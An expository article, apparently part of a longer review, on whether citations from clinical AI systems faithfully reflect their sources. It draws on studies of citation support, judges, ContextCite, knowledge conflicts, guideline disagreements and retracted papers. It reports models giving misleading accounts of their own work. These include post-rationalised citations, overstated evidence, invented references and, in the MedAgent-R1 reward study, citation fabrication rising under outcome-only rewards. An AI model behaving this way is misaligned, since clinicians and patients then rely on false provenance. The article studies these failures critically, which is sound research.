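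The instructions mattered more. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a quotation that supported every point in the claim, instead of a "short" one, Opus 5's score rose from 37.1% to 54.0% and GPT-5.4's from 75.6% to 88.2%. Across all the models, quotations became about a quarter longer. A developer could make this change in an afternoon, but clinicians would have more to read. Results also varied between runs. Two repeats of the original test each gave Opus 5 about 43%, so 37.1% is the lowest of its three results.

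Three small models failed at earlier stages of the evaluation. Only 69% of the quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the guideline, so a reader could not rely on them. GPT-4.1-mini often put all its citations at the end of an answer. When a citation counted only for the nearest claim, 50% of its claims had one. This rose to 84% when the researchers let a citation count for up to three preceding claims, but a clinician would still have to work out which source belongs to which claim.

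Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions were favourable. Every question had an answer in the guidelines, and the selected sections included the one the question was based on about 92% of the time. Clinicians also ask questions that no guideline in the collection answers, and the cited sources could support a smaller share of the statements in those cases.

### Partial support and falsehood

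A claim that goes beyond its quotation may still be correct, so the 63% figure is not an error rate for Opus 5. In one such claim, the model wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily "from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. The quotation gave the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12 weeks. The starting time may be correct, but a clinician would have to open the guideline to find out.

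A clinician would have to reject a false claim, not just look further. Of the 7,049 claims with a quotation across all fourteen models, the judge found only 2 that the quotation contradicted. More than two claims may be false, though, because any detail the quotation doesn't mention counts as an unsupported addition, whether it is true or false.

Some partial support is more worrying than a missing detail. Zhang and colleagues separated additions from three forms of overstatement:

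- A claim can inflate the strength of the evidence, for example by turning "may consider" into "should".
- It can widen the group of patients, for example from people with diabetes to everyone.
- It can present an association as a cause.

In these cases the source addresses the point but supports only a weaker claim. Opus 5 overstated its quotations in 54 claims (8% of the total) and GPT-5.4 in 24 (4%). These rates are much lower than the headline figures suggest, but the overstatements may matter more to patients. A doctor who reads that a patient "should" take a drug may not realise that the guideline only allows it as an option.

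### When training for right answers makes citations worse

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) found in *MedAgent-R1* that training can make a model's answers more accurate while its cited sources support its statements less well. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on examples of searching medical sources, listing evidence with citations and answering a question. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer.

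During training, average accuracy on four sets of medical questions rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims that had no citation, or whose citations did not support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. Chen and colleagues call this share the fabrication rate, although many of these claims cite a real document. In their example, a model recommends the right heart drug but says it prevents 38% of events, when the trial found 14%. Under a reward for right answers, that explanation scores as high as an accurate one.

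Their remedy was to withhold the reward for a right answer unless the citations supported every claim in the evidence list. Leaving out two smaller terms that govern searching, the new reward is

reward = A × G + 0.5 × F

A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An entailment model estimates the probability that each claim's own citations support it. If every estimate is above 0.7, G is 1 and F is their average. Otherwise, G is 0 and F is −0.5. A right answer with estimates of 0.9 throughout scores 1.45. A wrong answer with equally good citations scores 0.45, which is higher than the −0.25 for a right answer with one unsupported claim.

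With this reward, the share of uncited or unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy rose slightly to 75.1%. When the researchers gave the points for support even if the answer was wrong, the share was 12.8%, so the condition that the answer be right accounted for much of the reduction. Two physicians also judged a sample of 300 cited claims and found a similar gap between the model trained only on right answers (29.9%) and the final one (5.2%).

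Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on a model with 14 billion parameters, but nothing larger, so the effect may differ in the models behind commercial products. But the mechanism doesn't depend on size, and a model could exploit a similar gap in the reward rules for Alibaba's Quark.

### How far to trust an automated judge

Most of these results rely on a language model to judge whether a text supports a claim. Zhang and colleagues tested their judge by having two members of their team label 70 claims without seeing its labels. Cohen's kappa was 0.86 and 0.81 between the judge and each person, and 0.85 between the two people. They also repeated the evaluation with two other judges. Among claims with a quotation, the share of Opus 5's claims that were fully supported was 38% with the original judge, 39% with GPT-5-mini and 30% with Grok 4.3. For GPT-5.4, it was 77%, 76% and 64%. GPT-5.4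 therefore leads whichever judge is used, though the exact percentages depend on the judge.

The choice of judge can matter even more. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, gave five automated judges the same set of cited answers to scientific questions. The share of citations they rated as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. To see why, the researchers tested the judges on 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had already labelled:

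| Judge | Supported citations it accepted | Unsupported citations it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

The judges at the bottom caught nearly every bad citation but also rejected most of the good ones. Goo and colleagues attribute most of the higher rates to these false alarms. The three judges that gave numerical scores were about equally good at ranking supported citations above unsupported ones, so they differed mainly in their cutoffs. They also flagged different citations, with agreement of only 0.27 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 means that two judges never flag the same citation and 1 means that they always do.

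This makes it risky to compare rates across studies. In SourceCheckup, 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported, and in another study 63% of Opus 5's claims lacked full support. The studies used different judges, questions and definitions, so the higher figure doesn't show that citations have become worse. Comparisons within one study, such as Opus 5 against GPT-5.4, are much safer because the same judge assessed both.

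Goo and colleagues propose setting the line with human labels. A developer collects citations that people have found to be unsupported, has the judge score each one, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To catch at least a share 1 − α of bad citations, the developer uses the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where n is the number of labelled citations and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 of them and a target of 90%, k is 90. The system then flags every citation that scores no higher than the 90th. This catches a new unsupported citation at least 90% of the time, provided that it resembles the labelled ones. If errors in clinical use are subtler than those in the sample, the guarantee fails. It also puts no limit on the number of good citations the system flags, and clinicians may start to ignore a warning that appears too often.

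A more expensive model may not check citations any better. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 624 pairs of claims and citations, many with planted errors. In one pair, the claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum but cited a calculus textbook that calls it infinite. F1 scores for judging factual support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were too small to separate the models, although some cost more than ten times as much as others. The test covered many subjects but included only a little medicine.

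Some disagreements have no clear right answer. In the MedAgent-R1 study, physicians and the GPT-5.5 judge agreed on 91% of claims. They differed mostly over small steps of medical reasoning, of which physicians accepted 82% and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. For example, one source did not recommend a drug for patients with an eGFR, a measure of kidney function, below 30, and the model concluded that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needed no change in dose. That goes slightly beyond the source, since a warning against using a drug below 30 doesn't rule out a lower dose at some level above 30. Rashkin and colleagues' test depends on what a "generic hearer" would agree to, but a kidney specialist and a first-year resident may interpret the same sentence differently.

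## Did the model take its answer from the source it cites?

A check for support only compares a statement with the cited text, so it cannot show how the model produced the statement. As in the apixaban example, a model can take a dose from its weights and still cite a label that supports it. A log of the supplied passages, such as RETRO's, lists only what the model received, so it cannot show whether the answer came from the cited source.

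### Correct citations and faithful ones

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. To be faithful, it has to meet three conditions:

- the document is among those the model retrieved
- the document supports the statement
- the document had a causal effect on the statement

Wallat and colleagues use the example question "What is the capital of Germany?" One retrieved document says that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model answers "Berlin" from its weights and cites the first document because it agrees with that answer, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it cites the second because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is both unfaithful and incorrect. They call both cases post-rationalisation.

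The definition leads to two tests. If someone alters the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its statement or arrive at it another way. If someone adds irrelevant text and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-weight model, which was trained to give cited answers. The model answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short piece of each answer, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when it was a random one, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

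These percentages come from a test designed to provoke the behaviour, so they do not mean that half of all citations are unfaithful in ordinary use. The experiment also had no control. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated it with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and, as a control, checked how often the model cited the same passage without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When the researchers copied four words of its answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

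For relevant but uncited passages, the planted words drew the citation in 14% to 15% of cases on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9% on a third and 3% on a set based on web pages. The control mattered most for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. All of these answers cited such a passage somewhere before planting and 79% to 90% did afterwards, so the high rate after planting does not show that the planted words drew the citations.

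Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages could be following instructions when it cites the altered one, because that passage does contain the claim's words. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. Either way, a few matching words can determine which passage the model cites. A clinician who opened the passage could find the expected wording and be reassured, even though the answer had not depended on it.

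They also tested three search agents made by training the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points.

### Removing passages

A more direct way to find out whether a passage mattered is to take it out of the prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies this to any language model whose token probabilities are available. It keeps the original statement fixed, removes different combinations of passages, and measures how probable the statement remains.

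Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be 1 if a passage is in the prompt and 0 if it is not, and let f(v) be the probability of the statement given that combination. ContextCite converts the probability to a logit,

g(v) = log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))]

because probabilities stop at 0 and 1, while a linear model can predict any number. It then fits the model

g(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃

Here b is the estimated logit with no passages, and each weight w is one passage's score, the amount it adds to the logit. The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes small weights to zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few parts of the prompt.

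Suppose a system answers "2.5 mg twice daily" after receiving the apixaban label (passage 1), a guideline that mentions the rule briefly (passage 2) and a review of warfarin (passage 3). These invented probabilities show how the method works:

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of the statement | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | −2 |
| Guideline only | 0.27 | −1 |
| Label only | 0.73 | 1 |
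| Label and guideline | 0.88 | 2 |

Adding the warfarin review to any of these combinations doesn't change the logit, so w₃ is 0. With no passages the logit is −2, so b is −2. The label raises it by 3 and the guideline by 1, so w₁ is 3 and w₂ is 1. The model fits exactly, because −2 + 3 + 1 = 2, which is the logit with both the label and the guideline. If the answer cites only the guideline, the citation may well be correct, but the label influenced the answer more.

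Now suppose either document alone raises the probability to 0.88, and having both adds nothing. Removing one document at a time would then give both a score of zero. An ordinary linear fit to all the combinations would give each a weight of 2, correctly showing that both matter. But it would also predict a probability of 0.95 with both documents instead of 0.88, because a sum of separate effects cannot represent sources that duplicate each other, which are common in clinical collections.

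With more passages, the number of combinations grows too fast to try them all, so ContextCite samples them at random. It usually scores individual sentences, and in one example 32 runs were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Removing its top-scoring sentences lowered the probability of the statement at least as much as removing those chosen by simpler methods. Scores based on attention did nearly as well with Llama but poorly with Phi-3, which is a reason not to treat attention shares as a record of what a model used.

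Unlike the support checks, ContextCite looks for the text that led a model to make a statement, whether or not that text supports it. If a model misreads a sentence about treating clots and gives the wrong dose, no passage supports the dose, but ContextCite can still find the sentence that led to it. In tests with malicious instructions hidden in the prompt, it ranked the hidden text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

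Removing a passage is less informative when the model could have produced the answer without it. Suppose the statement has a probability of 0.95 with no passages and 0.96 with all three. The passages' weights then add up to only about 0.2. Removing the label gives the same result whether the model copied the dose from it or produced the dose from its own parameters.

### Changing a fact in the passages

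Changing a fact in the source shows whether the model took its answer from the source or from its weights, as in the earlier example of an apixaban label with a different age limit. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this on a large scale in *Cited but Unused*. They looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had relied on its weights.

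They tested six open models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights on general-knowledge questions. The share of answers that came from the weights ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, and this share tended to rise with size among the five Qwen models. When asked who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, Qwen2.5-7B dated the film to 1977 and cited three passages, although the altered passages gave 1952. The four larger models cited passages for 89% to 100% of the claims that came from their weights, about as often as for claims they had taken from the passages.

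The rates depend heavily on the details of the test. In an early version, the researchers left the original number in the passages' titles, where the models could still read it, and this raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 8.2% to 18.7%. The same model's rate also varied with the size of the change, from 4.6% when the false year was two to five years off to 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the 4.6% figure better indicates how models would treat a realistic correction.

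Abbas and colleagues then tried to identify the affected claims without editing anything. Given one claim from the weights and one from the passages, ContextCite told them apart correctly 51% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. An automated support check on the cited passage got 53%. They conclude that checking for support cannot reveal where a claim came from. Their test doesn't quite show this, because the edited passages contradicted the claims, and a better checker might have noticed the contradictions this one missed. In ordinary use, though, the passage and the weights usually agree, and then even a perfect support check would pass the citation wherever the claim came from.

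The best method compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, and averaged 79%, which is still too weak for a warning label in a clinical tool. Claims that come from the model's weights are rare, so more than half of the warnings would have been false alarms even if the tool flagged only the most suspicious claims. The method also detects claims the model could have produced alone, even if it took them from the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number without any passages for 220 of the tested claims, but it followed the altered passages on 191 of them.

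### Looking inside the network

All these tests measure only changes in the model's output. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) instead examined the computation that leads Llama-3.1-8B to produce a citation. They gave the model short questions, each with a single document, and told it to cite the document only if it had used it. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant one of similar structure.

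Their technique, activation patching, copies part of the network's internal state from one run into the other. If copying the output of one component from the relevant run makes the model more likely to cite in the irrelevant run, that component contributes to the decision. To measure the effect, they took the network's raw score for an opening square bracket, which starts a citation, and subtracted its score for a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. They called this the logit difference (LD) and calculated

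score = (patched LD − irrelevant LD) / (relevant LD − irrelevant LD)

For example, if the difference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after patching, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, which means the copied component has restored half of the tendency to cite.

No single component controlled citation. An early layer processed the name "Uganda" in the document, and the network then linked it to the same name in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but copying the internal state at its "Uganda" from one run to the other was enough to restore or disrupt the citation. Many components in the middle layers also contributed. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but copying in a single component typically restored only 10% to 30%.

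The network's state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on the citation. Van Dort and Heuss had expected it to be decisive, since a faithful citation should depend on how the model arrived at the answer. They suggest that the decision to cite may run in parallel with producing the answer and rely largely on matching names. If clinical systems do the same, matching names would be a poor way to identify the source, because the passages on atrial fibrillation and on leg clots both name apixaban.

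They adjusted the strength of these components and confirmed that this affects citation. Amplifying them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening a set of them by 40% removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. But a developer who amplified these components would get more citations without making the answers depend any more on the documents.

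The components also mattered on harder questions that required several documents, but the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%. The detailed analysis covers one small model, one document at a time and questions with one-fact answers. The researchers did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they could not establish whether that process overlaps with the one that produces the citation. A long clinical answer from a much larger model may work differently.

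### When the document and the weights disagree

A model that follows its source faithfully will repeat the source's errors. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) studied what models do when a document conflicts with the answer they would give without it. It used 1,294 questions in six fields, including 249 about drug doses from UpToDate. The researchers altered the answer in each document, multiplying doses by factors from 0.1 to 10, and compared six models' answers with and without the documents.

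GPT-4o adopted the document's error 61% of the time when its own answer was right and the document was wrong, and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. Both models switched to the right answer about 90% of the time when their own answer was wrong and the document was right. Correct documents raised GPT-4o's accuracy on drug doses from 58% to 86%.

The models were more likely to reject a document's value the further it was from their own answer. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, while UpToDate listed 30 mg. GPT-4o accepted 45 mg from an altered document but kept its own answer when the altered value was 300 mg. In a clinic, a tired reader is also most likely to miss a modest error like the 45 mg dose.

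As a simple remedy, Wu and colleagues kept the model's original answer whenever it ranked higher in confidence than the answer based on the document. GPT-4o's accuracy on the conflicts rose from 62% to 75%, but the model also kept its own wrong answer over a correct document about four times as often as before.

Newer models follow documents even more readily in simple tests. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 trivia questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. On their own, the models could answer only 52% and 62% of the questions correctly, so the false sentence often didn't replace a correct answer. But the rates of false answers were almost as high for the best-known facts. They fell to about 85% when the models had answered the question earlier in the conversation.

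The instructions had the largest effect. In a smaller test, all five models followed the false sentence every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the false sentence in 6% to 12% of cases. Clinical systems usually tell the model to answer from the passages, which makes its answers more likely to reflect both updates to the collection and errors in it.

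Models can follow the medical evidence they are given despite obvious warning signs. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatments in reports of real clinical trials with nonsense words, unrelated drugs, household objects or poisons. Nine models mostly drew the conclusions that the altered reports supported, even when the "treatment" was heroin or mustard gas. Telling them to be sceptical helped only a little. The test is somewhat unfair, because the questions asked what the given studies had found, and a model can report that accurately without endorsing it. But the answers rarely included the warning a clinician would expect.

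Some models make the opposite error and keep a wrong answer despite receiving a correct document. In *HealthContradict* (2025), a test of conflicting health information, this happened in 38% of cases with the medical model Meditron3-8B and in 67% with its general-purpose base model, Llama-3.1-8B. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents were least persuasive on changing or disputed facts. Medical guidance is often both, so the near-perfect rates on trivia may overstate how reliably a model follows a revised guideline.

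### Does the origin matter if the clinician can check?

A clinician who has read the apixaban label and confirmed the patient's age and weight can prescribe the right dose regardless of where the model got the rule. The objection that faithfulness is irrelevant therefore holds for statements a clinician has properly checked, but not for answers given after the source has changed or answers that nobody checks.

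If the FDA raised the age limit to 85, as in the earlier example, a system that relied on its weights could keep recommending 2.5 mg and cite a label that now contradicts it. Earlier checks would have found a correct citation and so would not have predicted the problem. Tests on current commercial models suggest that most would follow the new label if it were the only relevant passage, but an old guideline left in the same collection could still prevent them from doing so.

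Deleting a source from the collection is riskier than correcting it. If a journal retracts a trial and the hospital deletes it, the model can still repeat the finding from its weights and cite another paper with similar wording, and nothing in the prompt will contradict it. Since models tend to follow explicit text, adding a retraction notice to the collection should work better than deletion, though none of these studies compared the two.

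The hospital may also want to find the patients whose care the retracted trial affected. It could search its records for answers that cited the trial, but that list is reliable only if the citations are faithful. If they aren't, the list would miss answers that used the trial but cited something else, and include answers that would have been the same without the trial.

No one will fully check most answers in a busy clinic, so a hospital has to judge the system from a sample. If the sampled questions concern common rules, on which the model's weights and the documents agree, the system will look reliable whichever it relies on. That is weak evidence of how it will handle a new drug or a local protocol, where the weights may contain nothing useful. Evidence that the answers follow the documents would justify more confidence in these cases, provided the documents are sound and the search finds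 them.

A hospital can gather such evidence without access to the model's internals. In a test copy of its collection, staff can change a dose or an age limit by a plausible amount, ask the relevant questions again and count how many answers change. They would need to edit every passage and title that contains the old value, or the model could still find it there.

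## When is a supported statement still wrong for the patient?

An answer that follows its documents accurately can still mislead, because the documents may be weak, out of date or about other patients. Premise 4, that supported statements are true and fit the patient, therefore does not always hold. In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, Peng and Feng (2026) ask separately whether a cited source is real, whether it backs the particular statement, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation and decision. If an answer accurately quotes the apixaban rule for atrial fibrillation but the patient has a leg clot, the citation fails only on adequacy. To judge adequacy, a clinician needs facts that the quoted passage often omits, such as how the researchers ran the study, which patients they included and whether the journal later retracted the paper.

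### How certain is the evidence?

In 2020, Gautret, Lagier and colleagues published a paper on hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19. A system could have quoted its conclusions exactly, with a working link. But the trial was not randomized, so other differences between the groups could explain the result. The journal later retracted the paper. Its title included the words "non-randomized clinical trial", but a clinician who read only the system's answer would not have seen them.

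Evidence-based medicine handles such differences by grading the certainty of evidence. In the GRADE framework, evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty and evidence from observational studies starts at low certainty. Reviewers then lower the rating for flaws in the studies (risk of bias), conflicting results, wide margins of error (imprecision), signs of unpublished results, or indirectness, meaning that the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question.

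The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) used a modified version of GRADE for its blood pressure guideline (Coles, Fisher and colleagues, 2022, *Blood Pressure Targets in Adults With Hypertension*). Blood pressure is written as two readings in millimetres of mercury, systolic (when the heart contracts) over diastolic (between beats). The panel compared a treatment target of below 135/85 with one of below 140/90, using a Cochrane review of 11 randomised trials with 38,688 patients and an average follow-up of 3.7 years.

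| Outcome | Relative risk with the lower target (95% confidence interval) | Change per 1,000 patients | Reasons for a lower rating | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.95 (0.86 to 1.05) | 2 fewer | None | High |
| Heart attack | 0.84 (0.73 to 0.96) | 4 fewer | Risk of bias | Moderate |
| Stroke | 0.88 (0.77 to 1.01) | 3 fewer | Risk of bias, imprecision | Low |
| Other serious adverse events | 1.44 (1.32 to 1.59) | 30 more | Risk of bias, imprecision | Low |

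The stroke estimate loses one level of certainty for flaws in the trials and another because the interval runs from a 23% reduction to a 1% increase. The "high" in the first row means that the panel is confident in an estimate close to no difference, but a clinician who saw "high certainty" beside a citation might wrongly think it means that the lower target saves lives.

Even a careful guideline contains sentences that mislead when quoted alone. Coles and colleagues write that 137 patients need treatment to the lower target to prevent one heart attack, but the table shows four fewer heart attacks per 1,000 patients, which implies about 250. The smaller number comes from pooling the patients from all the trials and comparing raw percentages. The table's figure is calculated from the relative risk, which preserves the comparison within each trial, so it is the better estimate. A system that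 quoted 137 would be fully supported by the source but would nearly double the apparent benefit.

### Does the result transfer to this patient?

A relative risk becomes useful for one patient only when combined with that patient's own risk:

absolute benefit = baseline risk × (1 − relative risk)

Suppose the lower target cuts every patient's risk of a heart attack by 16%. If a patient's risk over the period is 5%, it falls by 0.8 percentage points, so doctors would have to treat 125 such patients to prevent one heart attack. For patients with a 0.5% risk, they would have to treat 1,250. The harms may not shrink as much, since a healthy patient can also faint from low blood pressure.

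The formula also assumes that the relative risk is the same for the patient as for the people in the trials. Patients in the trials behind the AAFP guideline were 63 years old on average and had a moderate to high risk of heart disease, and Coles and colleagues list younger people at low risk as a gap in the evidence. SPRINT, the best-known American trial of intensive treatment, excluded people with diabetes. An answer that cites it for a diabetic patient relies on a result from a different population, even if it reports every number correctly.

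### Two organisations, two targets

The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association (ACC/AHA) published their own guideline three years after the AAFP (Jones, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2025, *Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation and Management of High Blood Pressure*). Suppose two hypothetical patients without diabetes or heart disease both had readings well above 140/90 before treatment and now average 136/84 on one drug. One is 52 and has a 4% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, while the other is 68 and has a 15% risk. Should their doctors add a second drug?

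A system that retrieves the ACC/AHA guideline could answer that the goal is below 130/80 for all adults. This answer repeats the guideline's first take-home message almost word for word, but that message also includes special considerations for pregnancy, institutional care and limited life expectancy. A system that retrieves the AAFP guideline could answer that the target is below 140/90 and that both patients have reached it. Either answer would receive the highest score for citation support.

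For the 52-year-old, the two organisations are closer than these answers suggest. In the detailed recommendations, Jones and colleagues write that a systolic goal below 130 "may be reasonable" for people with a ten-year risk under 7.5%, and put this in class 2b, their weakest class of recommendation in favour of a treatment. The one trial they cite for it found lower blood pressure and less thickening of the heart muscle, and they call the second result an intermediate endpoint. The AAFP lets doctors consider a lower target if the patient prefers it. But Jones and colleagues also strongly recommend starting medication in low-risk patients whose pressure stays at 130/80 or above after three to six months of lifestyle changes. How firm their advice seems therefore depends on which line the system quotes.

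The ACC/AHA and the AAFP do disagree about the 68-year-old. The ACC/AHA recommends a systolic pressure below 130, and encourages getting below 120, to reduce both cardiovascular events and deaths. It gives the target of below 130 its strongest recommendation and its highest level of evidence. The AAFP panel found that a lower target did not further reduce deaths.

One reason is that the panels used different trials. The search for the Cochrane review behind the AAFP guideline ended in May 2019. The AAFP later searched up to December 2021 and found three relevant reports, which its panel discussed but left out of its evidence table. Jones and colleagues searched until June 2024 and cite a meta-analysis of seven trials in which a systolic target below 130 reduced deaths. They also judge the harms to be rare, with one extra case of low blood pressure for every 508 patients. The AAFP reports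 one extra serious adverse event for every 33 patients, but that figure covers many kinds of event.

Newer evidence can still fit a particular patient badly. In an exchange of letters in the AAFP's journal, *Benefits vs Harms of More Intensive Systolic BP Targets* (McDaniel and Jenkins, 2026) defended the lower target with a 2025 analysis. In that analysis, treating 58 patients intensively prevented one major cardiovascular event, and treating 55 caused one adverse event, usually mild. Mark Ebell and David Slawson replied that 83% of the data came from China. One trial in rural villages supplied 43%, and its comparison group ended with an average systolic pressure of 156, so in their view it compared intensive treatment with inadequate treatment. They also doubted the reporting of harms, because acute kidney injury affected 4.1% of intensively treated patients in SPRINT but only 0.1% in two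 large Chinese trials.

How a clinic measures blood pressure also matters. In an earlier editorial, *BP Target Should Be a Shared Decision That Balances Benefits and Harms*, Ebell and Slawson (2025) pointed out that SPRINT's staff left patients alone in a quiet room for five minutes and then averaged three automated readings. Ebell and Slawson estimate that 140/90 in an ordinary clinic may correspond to 130/80 under this procedure. If so, the two invented patients, at 136/84 in the clinic, could already be below the ACC/AHA goal. McDaniel and Jenkins reply that most trials in the newer analysis used staff-attended measurements, which are closer to routine practice. They add that a goal of 130 leaves a margin because most trials aimed for 120.

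Each side also distrusts the other's judgement. Ebell and Slawson argue that specialists dominated the ACC/AHA panel, which had no representatives from the AAFP or the American College of Physicians. Ebell is himself a deputy editor of the AAFP's journal. But the dispute is not strictly between specialties, because McDaniel and Jenkins are family physicians.

The editorial also shows how a real source can misreport another. Ebell and Slawson write that the only significant benefit in the Cochrane review was three fewer strokes per 1,000 patients. According to the AAFP's table, which uses the same review, the reduction in heart attacks was significant but the reduction in strokes was not. A system could cite the editorial accurately for a statement that the review appears to contradict.

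On this evidence, the case for a lower target is much stronger for the 68-year-old than for the 52-year-old, provided the 68-year-old tolerates the extra drug and the clinic measures carefully. That judgement depends on the risk threshold, the search dates, the trial populations and the measurement method, none of which appears in either headline recommendation. It also depends on how the patient weighs a small chance of avoiding a heart attack against side effects and another daily pill.

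### Guidance that has changed

In 2017 the AAFP and the American College of Physicians jointly recommended a blood pressure target below 150/90 for people aged 60 and over. Coles and colleagues describe that guideline as out of date. A filter that rejects old documents would exclude the guideline itself, but Ebell and Slawson's table of targets, published in December 2025, still lists the 2017 target beside the current ones without marking it as superseded. A system could therefore take an abandoned target from a recent article.

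An old recommendation can also mislead by omission. The 2025 ACC/AHA guideline, which replaced the 2017 version, added atenolol, a beta blocker, to the list of drugs to avoid in patients with hypertension who are pregnant or planning a pregnancy. If a system quotes the older list, every drug on it is correctly listed, but a clinician who checks it for atenolol will find no warning.

### Retracted papers

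A retraction does not change the text of a paper, so a statement can still match a paper that the journal has withdrawn. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers, including the hydroxychloroquine study. For each paper, they requested an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether it was retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, with all five answers correct for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools built for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did not get all five right for any paper.

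The overviews and article lists are closer to ordinary use, because a clinician who asks about a treatment has no particular paper in mind. In these answers, the tools each included between 2 (Microsoft Copilot) and 8 (SciSpace) of the 15 retracted papers without a warning. The researchers built the questions from each paper's keywords, so the papers were more likely to appear than they would be in everyday use.

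Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked three models 93 questions about retracted stem-cell papers. Each question asked which study had reached a particular conclusion, so naming the paper was correct if the model also mentioned the retraction. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and gave no warning in more than a third of them. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper but invented references in 82 of its 93 answers, so a low rate of citing retracted work does not by itself show that a model's answers are good.

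The worst result came from ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small 2024 model. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked it to assess 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. Companies have since replaced the models used in all three studies, so the rates may have improved. But a model can still mention a retraction only if its weights or the retrieved text contain that information.

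### Evidence that the answer leaves out

Citation recall and precision measure only the statements and citations in an answer, so leaving out a contrary trial doesn't lower either score. A system that cited McDaniel and Jenkins's letter but not the reply would give an accurate but one-sided account.

Qi and Pan (2026), in *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine*, asked three models without retrieval to name three key trials of immunotherapy as the first treatment for advanced lung cancer, and repeated the request five times. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named KEYNOTE-024 every time, but ChatGPT's other frequent choices were CheckMate 227 and KEYNOTE-042, while Gemini's were KEYNOTE-189 and CheckMate 9LA. All of these trials exist and their references were traceable, yet a clinician would have seen different evidence depending on the model.

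Models given the source documents can still make errors or leave out part of the task. Qi and Pan gave the models full reports of five trials of a heart failure treatment and asked for a combined analysis. ChatGPT used all five and got all 48 of its checked figures right, but it did not compare subgroups of patients as asked. DeepSeek-R1 could process only three of the five reports, and 58 of its 82 figures were right. Gemini extracted no data and explained how to do a meta-analysis instead.

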